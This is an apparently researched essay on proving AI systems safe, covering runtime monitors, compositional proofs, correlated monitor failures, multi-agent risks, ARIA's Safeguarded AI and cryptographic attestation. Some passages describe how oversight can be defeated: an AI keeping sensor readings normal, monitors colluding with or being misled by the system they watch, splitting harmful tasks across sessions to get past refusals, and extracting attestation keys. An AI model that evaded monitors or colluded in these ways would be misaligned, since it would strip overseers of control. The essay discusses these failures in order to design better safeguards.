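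For some systems, the proof can determine what the monitor should check. In 2014 Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into tests that a program can run on live measurements. As long as the measurements pass, the real system is behaving as the model allows, so the proof still applies.

The monitor also has to react in time. In the second water tank example, the model's maximum rise was 4 centimetres a minute, but a pressure change caused a rise of 7. If this first happens at a level of 80, the monitor reads 87 and shuts the valve, but if it happens at 96, the monitor reads 103 and the tank has already passed its limit. A controller that opens the valve only at 93 or below would leave enough room, provided that the rise is never more than 7. The monitor therefore also needs a world model, a more cautious one that limits how wrong the first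 can be.

Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller may take any action as long as a backup could still bring the system to safety. If the model predicts that the next steps would make this impossible, the backup takes over. The developer then has to verify the advanced controller only a couple of steps ahead, which leaves less time for errors to accumulate. The model must still predict reliably whether the backup can bring the system to safety.

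Monitors are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose the model gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million per step, but the true figure is one in 100,000. The system would run for 100,000 steps on average before the catastrophe happened, and until then the monitor would have no evidence that the model's estimate was too low.

A superintelligence might also keep the measurements normal while it does something the sensors do not record. The backup can fail too, because some harm can't be undone. Engineers can return a power grid to manual control, but no similar step exists once people have learned a dangerous idea.

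## Checking whether proofs about parts add up to a safe system

A certificate for a large system will rarely consist of one proof, because a single proof about everything would be too large to find. Developers would write separate proofs for the gatekeeper, the monitor, the backup controller and the machines they run on. Somebody then has to show that these proofs together imply the whole system is safe. In the example of two tanks on one water main, each controller had a correct proof and one tank still overflowed.

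### Promises that rely on each other

Few parts work properly in every possible setting, so a proof about a part usually shows that it behaves as specified as long as its surroundings do too. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The agent stays within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the service supplies invalid ones, the proof no longer guarantees that the agent stays within the limit.

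Assume-guarantee reasoning combines such proofs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the joining of parts to two checks:

1. The parts' guarantees, together with what one may assume about the outside world, imply every part's assumptions.
2. The parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole.

With these checks, the designers would have found the fault in the two tanks on paper, provided they had written down their assumptions. The proof for tank B relies on the assumption that tank A's valve never shuts while B's is open. Tank A's controller cannot guarantee this, because it must shut the valve when tank A is nearly full.

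The difficult case is circular, with each part's guarantee depending on the other's. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains it with two tiny programs. One controls a number c and repeatedly sets it to the current value of a second number, d. The other controls d and repeatedly sets it to the current value of c. Both numbers start at 0.

Suppose one program is guaranteed to keep c at 0 as long as d is 0, and another is guaranteed to keep d at 0 as long as c is 0. It follows that both numbers stay at 0, even though the reasoning looks circular. For either number to change, one program would have to change its number first, and that would violate its guarantee because the other number would still be 0.

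If we replace "is always 0" with "eventually becomes 1" in both promises, the same programs still satisfy them, because a program that copies a 1 produces a 1. But when the two run together, both numbers stay at 0 for ever. Neither program violates its promise, because each promise applies only if the other number becomes 1.

Logicians call something a safety property if a system can violate it only at a definite moment, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "safety". Staying at 0 is a safety property, because a number that leaves 0 does so at a definite moment. Eventually producing a 1 is not, because a program that hasn't produced a 1 yet could still do so later. *A Logical View of Composition* explains that the circular argument is unsound in general but works for safety properties under some further conditions.

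One of these conditions, from Abadi and Lamport, is that a part must keep its promise until after its surroundings have broken theirs. If each program promised only that its number is 0 in any minute when the other number is 0, both could jump to 1 in the same minute without breaking either promise. The delay rules this out and makes the argument an induction over time, like the one for a single tank.

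Plans for controlling AI often contain promises to act. Suppose an operator promises to shut a system down once the monitor raises an alarm, and the monitor is designed to raise one once the operator reports something odd. Both can behave as promised forever without an alarm or a shutdown, because each is waiting for the other. An examiner should trace each chain of promises back to a part that acts without waiting for another, such as a monitor that raises the alarm whenever a sensor reading passes a limit.

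### Why two secure parts can leak a secret

An examiner can tell from the record of a single run whether a system reached a bad state, but not whether it kept information secret. A standard definition of secrecy, noninterference, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what public users see. Checking this means comparing what public users saw with what they would have seen if the other users had acted differently. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a claim about the whole set of a system's possible runs a hyperproperty.

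They give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so an observer who sees a 1 cannot infer the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original could not have done, yet it reveals the secret. Removing some of a system's possible runs can never add a bad state, but it can destroy secrecy, because the removed runs could have produced the same output from a different secret.

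Joining two parts also removes possible runs, because each part restricts what the other receives. Daryl McCullough published an example in the 1980s that works roughly as follows. Two machines handle secret messages, and each may send any number of them unprompted. At a stop signal, each machine publishes whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Someone who watches only one machine and sees "odd" learns nothing about the messages that machine received, because the machine may have sent any number of its own.

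The two machines can be connected so that everything one sends goes straight to the other, while one of them also receives secret messages from outside. Each message between them adds one to both totals, so the totals differ only by the number of messages from outside. If one machine publishes "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that at least one secret message has arrived, so the pair leaks information even though each machine is secure on its own.

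McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which connections between parts can break secrecy properties. These properties generally survive when parts run side by side without interacting, or in a chain where information flows one way. Feedback, where output returns to an earlier part, often breaks them. McLean also points out that Abadi and Lamport's rule does not apply to secrecy properties, because it covers only properties of single runs. Separability does survive feedback, but it is very strict. It requires secret and public activity to be completely independent, so the secret side cannot even react to public information.

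This matters for containment because a developer may want to prove that an AI cannot smuggle out its weights or a hidden message. AI agents and their tools constantly exchange messages, and this kind of two-way connection often breaks secrecy. A separation kernel such as seL4 can block unplanned channels, but ruling out leaks through the planned ones still requires a proof about the whole system.

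### Guarantees built to combine

Cryptographers had a similar problem, because a protocol that was secure alone could fail when other protocols ran at the same time. In 2001 Ran Canetti published a stricter definition of security, universal composability, that avoids this:

1. Describe an ideal service, in which an imaginary and perfectly trustworthy party does the job. For a sealed-bid auction, this party collects the bids and announces only the winner and the price.
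2. Imagine an outside observer who chooses everyone's inputs, cooperates with the attacker, and may run any other protocols at the same time.
3. Call the real protocol secure if, for every feasible attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal service that such an observer cannot tell apart from it.

Canetti proved that any larger system that is secure with the ideal service remains secure when the real protocol replaces that service. The small chances of failure add up predictably. If an observer's advantage in telling the protocol from the ideal service is at most 2^-80 for each use, it is at most about 2^-70 for a system with a thousand uses.

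This definition is so strong that two parties cannot meet it for some basic tasks without outside help, as Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed, also in 2001. One such task is committing to a hidden value and revealing it later. The parties can meet the definition for this task if, for example, they both trust a public random string that neither of them chose.

Universal composability shows that researchers can design guarantees that still hold when parts are combined. To use it for a superintelligence, they would first need to describe the ideal service. A few lines are enough to describe an ideal auction, but nobody has written such a description for "a safe adviser on any subject". The real system may do anything the ideal service permits, so an error in the description would carry over to every system that uses it.

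RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, plans to study whether guarantees still hold when developers combine models with tools, people and institutions. Shafi Goldwasser founded it with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The institute is at an early stage and has not yet settled its working groups' topics.

### Accidents without a faulty part

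Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that safety is a property of whole systems and not of their parts. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes accidents in which every part worked as specified and the danger came from how the parts interacted.

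One of these cases is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. The lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could switch off the engines. Tests showed that the jolt when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, could produce a brief false signal, which the software would store. When the software began to use the sensor data at 40 metres, a stored signal would have made it switch off the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

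The investigators considered this the most probable cause but could not be certain, because the lander sent no data during the descent. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, and the software requirements did not mention the false signals. Separate proofs that the legs and the software met their requirements would therefore not have revealed the problem. The software worked correctly only if a touchdown signal meant contact with the ground, which the designers of the legs could not have guaranteed. Assume-guarantee reasoning might have exposed this mismatch, but only if someone had written the assumption down.

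Leveson counts operators, managers and regulators as parts of a system. The method she recommends starts with the losses people want to prevent and works down to the instructions each person or machine must not give. A proof about software comes late in this analysis, after people have decided what the software must never do in each situation.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry also start from the whole system in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but are more hopeful about formal methods. Engineers can start with the rule that a car must not hit pedestrians and work out what the car needs from its image recogniser, without formally defining correct recognition.

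Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Seshia developed a way to do this in 2017. They analyse the car twice, once with a recogniser that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. The recogniser matters only in situations where the two results differ. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, even a perfect recogniser cannot prevent the collision. If the pedestrian is in view from 60 metres away, the recogniser may miss them several times, as long as it detects them once while the car is still at least 25 metres away and the car then keeps braking. Engineers can test this requirement, which comes from the specification for the whole car.

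So Leveson's argument is an objection to certifying parts in isolation, not to formal specification itself. Dalrymple and colleagues apply their guarantee to the AI agent together with its hardware, software and other physical components. It is harder to decide where the system ends. For emergency braking, the system may only need to include a car and a stretch of road, but for a superintelligence it would have to include everyone who uses the AI and the other AIs it deals with.

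### Redundant checks and shared causes

If one check is not reliable enough, a developer can add another. Suppose two checks each miss one in 10,000 dangerous outputs. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same dangerous output once in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that makes both checks fail. The pair then fails about once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often as if the checks were independent. The remaining failures coincide by chance only about once in 120 million cases, which adds almost nothing. A system that faced a million dangerous outputs a day would have about ten joint failures a day instead of one every hundred days.

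Engineers call this common-cause failure, and adding more checks of the same kind does not remove it. Three independent checks would all fail once in a trillion cases, but if the shared cause disables all three, they still fail together once in 100,000 cases. For two checks to fail together only about once in 100 million cases, a developer would have to reduce the share of failures that come from the common cause from one in 10 to less than one in 10,000.

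In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still tend to make mistakes in the same places.

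Checks on an AI have even more causes of failure in common. Two AI monitors may come from the same base model, or from different models trained on much the same text. If they read the same transcript, one deceptive passage can mislead both. They may also run on the same servers, rely on the same specification, or share copied code, as Lean and lean4lean did.

Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this effect across more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used ordinary questions, not attempts to get past a monitor, but its results suggest that independent errors are a poor default assumption for AI monitors too.

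As with proof checkers, these rates don't apply to an adversary that searches for something every check will miss. Two AI monitors could also cooperate with the system they watch. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of collusion, in which agents coordinate to get around their individual constraints.

An examiner can estimate how much the failures of two checks overlap without running hundreds of millions of tests, by collecting inputs that fool one check and trying them on the other. If 3 out of 30 fool both, about a tenth of the first check's failures are shared by the second, and any claim that both fail together only once in 100 million times is wrong. Checks that work in different ways should overlap less. For example, a proof checker, a hardware limit and a human reviewer have fewer weaknesses in common than three language models.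 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for safety controls that account for correlated failures, and for tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

### Certificates for controllers and agents

Compositional proofs work best for controllers of physical machines. The usual tool is a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that serves the same purpose as the invariant in the tank proof. It is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step of the system can take it from 0 or below to above 0. "Level minus 100" works for a tank, but people may not find a suitable function by hand for a drone in gusty wind.

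Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the certificate. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), this usually takes two stages. The network first learns to satisfy the conditions on sampled states, and a verifier then has to prove that they hold in all the states between the samples. If the proof succeeds, it is valid regardless of how the network was trained. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for certificates used to design controllers assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on solvers whose running time can grow exponentially with the network's size.

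A certificate for each machine in a group may not show that the group is safe. Suppose that each self-driving car in a line makes an error in its gap 10% larger than the error in the gap ahead. Each car is stable when it follows a steady leader, but an error of 1 metre at the front grows to 6.7 metres after twenty cars (1.1^20), and cars may collide. Engineers call a line string stable if errors do not grow along it. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no earlier learned certificates for this property in large connected systems.

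Capucci and Myers apply assume-guarantee reasoning to a related kind of stability. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its resting state, somewhat like energy. If the function always decreases when nothing disturbs the system, the system settles into that state. For a part that receives inputs from other parts, the guarantee is weaker. The part stays close to rest as long as those inputs stay small.

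Two neighbouring rooms with separate thermostats can be unstable together even if each would be stable next to a room with a constant temperature. Each minute, a thermostat removes half of its room's deviation from the target temperature, but a fraction k of the other room's deviation leaks in. Both rooms start 1 degree too warm. If k is 0.3, each deviation shrinks by 20% a minute and is about 0.1 degrees after ten minutes. If k is 0.6, each deviation grows by 10% a minute and is about 2.6 degrees after ten minutes.

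Capucci and Myers require the connections to leave "enough slack", which in this example means that k must be below 0.5. They contribute a general algebra that tracks the slack as parts join into larger parts, so nobody has to analyse the whole from scratch. The algebra also covers systems with probabilities and hidden information, though they still want to develop those cases further. The work, funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, is abstract mathematics so far, and they leave practical tools for the future.

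*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends Necula's idea from programs to single actions by AI agents that use online services. In its example, an agent plans a trip under a contract that lets it spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. With every request, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps all the rules, whatever the service replies. A small program called the Airlock checks the proof before it carries out the request, so even a malicious agent can't break the rules. If a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists and the Airlock doesn't carry out the request.

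Developers can prove properties of payments and bookings separately and then combine the results. Ciliberto and colleagues show that this works if neither part makes changes that the other part's proof rules out. They list the remaining assumptions and assign each to the party responsible for it. For instance, the payment company has to respect the limit in each instruction, and the hotel has to hold the room.

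The construction covers one agent under one contract. Two agents with budgets of 2,000 euros each can both keep to their contracts and still overdraw a shared account that contains 3,000. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract should reserve enough to cover everything other users of the account may withdraw. This works for money because the withdrawals have a known limit. A contract could not make a similar reserve for an agent's effect on people's opinions, for example, because that effect has no known limit.

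In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a comparable guarantee for the software layer through which an AI agent acts. The guarantee covers every effect that passes through the modelled interface, but not faults in the operating system or hardware beneath it.

### Many copies, human users and other AIs

Companies may run thousands of copies of a successful AI, and the copies share nearly every cause of failure. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one copy fails each day, and people can probably deal with it. If they all fail for the same reason, none fails for about 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a certificate that limits only each copy's risk would not distinguish them. It also needs to limit how many copies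 can fail together.

Agents can be dangerous together even if none of them fails. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) give an example with two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 sends the number 1, and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it receives a 2. Each agent is harmless alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allows both pairs must include all four agents. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

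This rules out simply labeling individual agents "safe", but not assume-guarantee reasoning. Receiver 1 is safe alone only because nobody sends it anything. A certificate for it would need to include the assumption that no message contains a 1, and an examiner would then see at once that sender 1 violates that assumption.

In a more serious case, no agent ever runs a dangerous program, whatever messages it receives, but two agents together compute exactly what such a program would. One agent can disguise some data with a simple calculation, and the other can reverse that calculation while doing the rest of the work. Franco and Gershenson point out that a monitor observing only one of the agents cannot detect this, even if it recognises every dangerous program. It would have to observe both agents, which may belong to different companies.

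Attackers can already use this against language models. Franco and Gershenson cite experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks given to them whole. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate session, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%.

AI systems also combine abilities in ordinary work. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, examined 900 records of AI systems that used several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that required several abilities at once. Such steps are usually harmless, but they allow two agents to do something that neither could do alone. Given a complete list of rules for what each combination of abilities makes possible, a computer can quickly work out everything a group of agents could do, but nobody could write such a list for agents that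 invent new methods.

One could verify all the agents together as a single large system. This is possible in principle for agents with finite memory, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with a million possible states each have a trillion joint states, and ten have 10^60. Franco and Gershenson prove that the general problem is intractable in the worst case even when each agent is simple enough to check completely.

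*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that developers test all the agents together, set up as they will be in use, over many rounds, because some failures take time to build up. This is sensible for a fixed group within one company, but on the open internet the group changes all the time. A hundred kinds of agent form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a new kind may appear after the tests.

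How agents interact can matter as much as the agents themselves. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used automatic pricing for the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round until one copy cost more than $23 million.

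Groups of language models have subtler versions of this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which the models speak can dramatically change a group's answer, and that early judgments spread through the group whether or not they are correct. Some groups also met a fairness target by giving up on the task. The paper concludes that the pattern of connections is the main factor in whether such systems are safe. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since a single dangerous agent can do harm in any arrangement, but the results do show that good individual models are not enough to make a group safe.

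An assume-guarantee proof has to assume how a human user or operator will behave, because nobody can prove it. A certificate might assume that an operator responds to every alarm within a minute. Tests with real operators can provide evidence for this, but the result depends on the other parts of the system. If a monitor raises fifty false alarms a day, the operator may learn to ignore it, even if it detects every real danger as its specification requires. The developer should therefore measure the operator's response with the actual monitor over months of use, and again whenever the monitor changes.

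Assumptions about other developers' AIs are the hardest to justify. A certificate might assume that no other system sends a certain kind of message, tries to copy the AI's weights, or persuades the AI's operators to switch off the gatekeeper. The developer cannot enforce these assumptions. A regulator could, but only if it licensed every system capable of breaking them and rechecked existing certificates each time it approved a new system.

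## Judging whether scientists would accept the proof

Even if an examiner is satisfied with the proof, the specification, the world model and how they fit together, the petition still calls for a broad scientific consensus. Many other people would have to reach the same conclusion, including scientists in rival companies and countries who may never see the system. They can all rerun the proof checker, but that doesn't settle the most likely disagreements, which are about whether the specification forbids the right things, whether the world model is accurate, and how much risk is acceptable.

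### What scientists can still dispute

Formal proof has ended a scientific dispute before. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof relied on so much computation that the twelve referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and colleagues then wrote a formal proof, finished in 2014, which ended the doubts. But mathematicians had never disagreed about what the conjecture meant, it was not a prediction about the physical world, and nobody had to decide how much risk of error was tolerable.

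A safety certificate has none of these advantages. Suppose a proof shows that a system has at most a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe if the world model is right. Two scientists accept the proof, and both think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the model leaves out something important. The first puts the probability of such an omission at 1% and estimates the total risk at about 0.11%. The second puts it at 20% and estimates the total risk at about 2%. If the maximum acceptable risk is 1%, only the first would lift the ban.

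Evidence about the world model would bring the two scientists closer to agreement than a better proof would. Even if a better proof reduced the 0.01% to zero, their estimates would still be 0.1% and 2%. But suppose the world model passes a test that a complete model is 20 times as likely to pass as an incomplete one. The second scientist's 20% probability that the model is incomplete would then fall to about 1.2%, and their estimate of the total risk to about 0.13%. A developer who wants a consensus should therefore spend more on such tests than on tightening a bound that everyone already accepts.

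Science cannot determine the 1% limit in this example. Scientists can estimate a risk, but whether it is worth taking depends on what people value and who bears it. In the May 2026 plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann (2026) therefore wants research on how people with different interests can deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. The choice of method can greatly change the limit. Suppose three countries would tolerate a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 1,000, one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. The average is about one in 3,000, which is close to what the least cautious country wants. The median is one in 100,000, and requiring unanimous agreement gives one in 10 million.

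Current opinion suggests that the limit would be contentious. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which most of the national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The survey had only 111 respondents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, and few would count as scientists for the petition's purposes. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the petition, also supported the survey. The survey also found that the US government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim, so at present it would have to rely on others to examine a certificate.

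### Where researchers rank formal proof

Researchers who set priorities for AI safety do not treat formal proof as the main way to achieve it. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability, each out of 5, and the survey multiplied the two scores. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 and 4.22, for a product of 19.7 out of 25. Six of the ten most promising approaches aimed to improve tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation and monitoring generally scored higher than theoretical work.

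Some of the highest scores came from only four respondents each, so the exact order means little. Multiplying importance by tractability also favours work that can succeed soon. An approach with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one with 4 for each gets 16. A specialist could therefore give proof a low score and still think it would be the best evidence available if anyone achieved it.

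*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and workshops, recommends several measures, including formal verification of security properties, risk management for AI agents, and rules for what agents may do when they interact. The agenda discloses that Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, could gain customers from these recommendations. This is a reason to give the agenda's endorsement of formal verification somewhat less weight.

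The closest thing to an international scientific position is the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda first drawn up in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the original division into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. Guaranteed safety belongs mainly to the second area, which covers specifying and designing a system and verifying that it works as specified. The agenda thus includes proof alongside testing and monitoring but does not make it a condition for advanced AI.

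The list of contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is still encouraging. It includes people from the Shanghai AI Lab and a Chinese government research academy, the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, and India's technology ministry. People from rival states can evidently agree on which problems to work on. Agreeing that somebody has solved them is much harder, because a country may gain or lose a great deal from that verdict, whereas a research agenda isn't binding.

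### ARIA's attempt to build a consensus

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt so far to produce such an agreement by demonstration. In 2024 Dalrymple hoped to persuade rival developers to use gatekeepers by showing that leading AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This would include jobs that nobody would give to an AI without those guarantees, such as balancing a power grid.

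The plan changed abruptly in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed for the £18 million machine-learning arm, that he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's reason was that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that a specialised team was supposed to develop. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed.

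By May 2026 the prospects for an international consensus had also worsened, and Ammann gave this as the reason for turning to society's resilience against AI-related harm. The first field of application was cybersecurity, where verified software has already withstood attack. Dalrymple's other reasons for starting there were that society may have less time before AI changes it, and that people find out sooner in information technology whether something works. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

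These reasons count against the timetable more than against the method. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to persuade governments, but it also makes proofs and models easier to produce. The results on compiled libraries since then suggest that Dalrymple was right not to fund a specialised prover. The view that a consensus is now less likely is a political judgement, and neither document reports a technical result that counts against gatekeepers.

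Two remarks in the new plan do concern the method. The first is that in fields where causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology, climate and economics, Ammann expects that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent, not that it is correct. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be badly wrong, and much of what a superintelligence could do to society falls within such fields. The second is an admission that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A checker makes it safe to accept proofs from an untrusted AI, but people also rely on AI when they write specifications and models, as the problem of silent correction showed.

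The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann says one of its intended effects is to change what engineers, regulators and safety researchers think is possible, by producing working systems with quantitative guarantees. One of the projects it funds, Keystone, aims to build software for serving language models to many customers at once, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a failure to keep customers' queries separate on a shared GPU could now be very serious. If Keystone succeeded, it would show that proofs can protect the infrastructure of real AI services, but not whether anyone can prove something comparable about the models those services run.

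### An institute modelled on cryptography

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has taken up the more ambitious goal of specifying safety properties in advance and then inventing mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. One of its founders, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. The founders compare AI safety today with early encryption, when people designed a cipher, waited for somebody to break it, and patched it. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined precisely what "secure" meant and built schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions.

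Cryptography is a useful comparison because cryptographers also had to learn how to agree on when to trust a proof. A proof in cryptography usually shows that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that everyone believes is hard. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, so cryptographers publish the scheme and attack it for years. In July 2022, the US standards agency NIST moved an encryption scheme called SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for methods that resist quantum computers. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE was eleven years old by then, and many experts had examined it.

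The process worked, since the attack came before anyone depended on SIKE, but eight years passed between NIST's call for candidates in 2016 and its first finished standards in 2024. On whether its own approach is fast enough, RESI says that it has to be, and points to help from AI tools and to past periods of rapid progress in cryptography. The approach may be fast enough for definitions and theorems. But under the ban nobody could attack a real superintelligence the way cryptographers can attack a real cipher without hurting anyone, so the public attacks would have to be on its specification, its world model and weaker systems of the same design.

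### Certificates that rivals can check

Such public scrutiny is hard to combine with secrecy. A company won't hand its model to a competitor, and a government may regard the model as a military asset. Ammann observes that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it, and names zero-knowledge proofs among the tools that might let organisations that don't trust each other share a certificate. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

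It starts by turning the statement into arithmetic. Gabbay shows how to translate a logical condition into an expression that is 0 if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the expressions for A and B.
- "A or B" becomes their product.

For example, a rule might require that a manager has approved an invoice (m = 1) and that the invoice is in currency 3 or 5. The expression for this rule is (m − 1)² + (c − 3)²(c − 5)². It equals 0 for an approved invoice in currency 5 and 1 for an approved invoice in currency 4.

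The proof restates a long computation as a claim that two very large polynomials are the same. The recipient can compare them at one random point instead of term by term. This nearly always exposes a false claim, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the point is chosen from 2^128 numbers, a false claim passes with a probability of about one in 2^108. The sender must first commit to the secret data by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint that fits only those data, so that nobody can change them after learning the random point.

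The sender keeps the data secret by mixing random numbers into the answers. In 1985, Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave the precise requirement that the recipient, working alone and without the secret, could have produced a record of the exchange that looks just as convincing. The record therefore can't contain any information about the secret. It convinces the recipient only because the sender had to answer questions that nobody could predict.

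This works for formal proofs as well. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, which lets someone show that they have a valid Lean proof of a public theorem while keeping the proof secret. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in one basic Lean library and 14.1% of those in Lean's main mathematical library, taking at most four and a half minutes each. A developer could in principle use a successor to show that the system with a certain fingerprint meets a published specification. But the proofs for compiled libraries average well over a million lines each, so the technique is still far from being able to do this.

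Scientists would still need to see the specification and the world model in full. If a developer hid those too, scientists would learn only that some system satisfies some formula, and they could not catch errors like the trivial specifications and false definitions that people have found in published files. A few details may have to stay secret, such as a list of forbidden DNA sequences, which would help a terrorist. Rival governments could each appoint experts to read these details under supervision.

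### Showing which system the certificate covers

The recipient also has to know that the certified system is the one in use. One way is to prove for each answer that it came from the model with the published fingerprint. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, a service with a million requests a day would need more than 10,000 provers running continuously. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures what makes such proofs slow and which chips could speed them up. It covers running a model and adjusting a small part of its weights, but it covers training only at a small scale, so a cryptographic record of how somebody trained a leading model is still far off.

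Proving a random sample of answers takes less work than proving all of them. The developer could commit to every answer as it leaves the system, and an inspector could later pick 300 at random and demand proofs. If an uncertified model produced 1% of the answers, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it produced one answer in a million, the chance would be about 0.03%. Sampling can therefore discourage a company from routinely substituting a cheaper model, but not from using an uncertified one for a single dangerous task.

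The faster alternative is attested hardware:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a signed list of the matching public keys.
2. When the chip starts, it computes the fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded.
3. The recipient sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, and the recipient compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate.

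The method slows the model down very little, and the chips it needs are already on sale. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates it as near-term instead of ready for use only because AI companies do not offer it to the people who use their models. Certificates for each output still require research, which the paper treats as more urgent than their present state suggests.

Attestation is trustworthy only if the chip is secure and its maker is honest. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American manufacturer had not kept copies of the keys, and the developer whom the inspector distrusts has physical access to the chips. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of Intel and AMD servers and extract their attestation keys. With such a key, a developer could run one model and produce a signed statement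 that it was running another. Inspectors would therefore also need seals, cameras or their own devices in the data centre.

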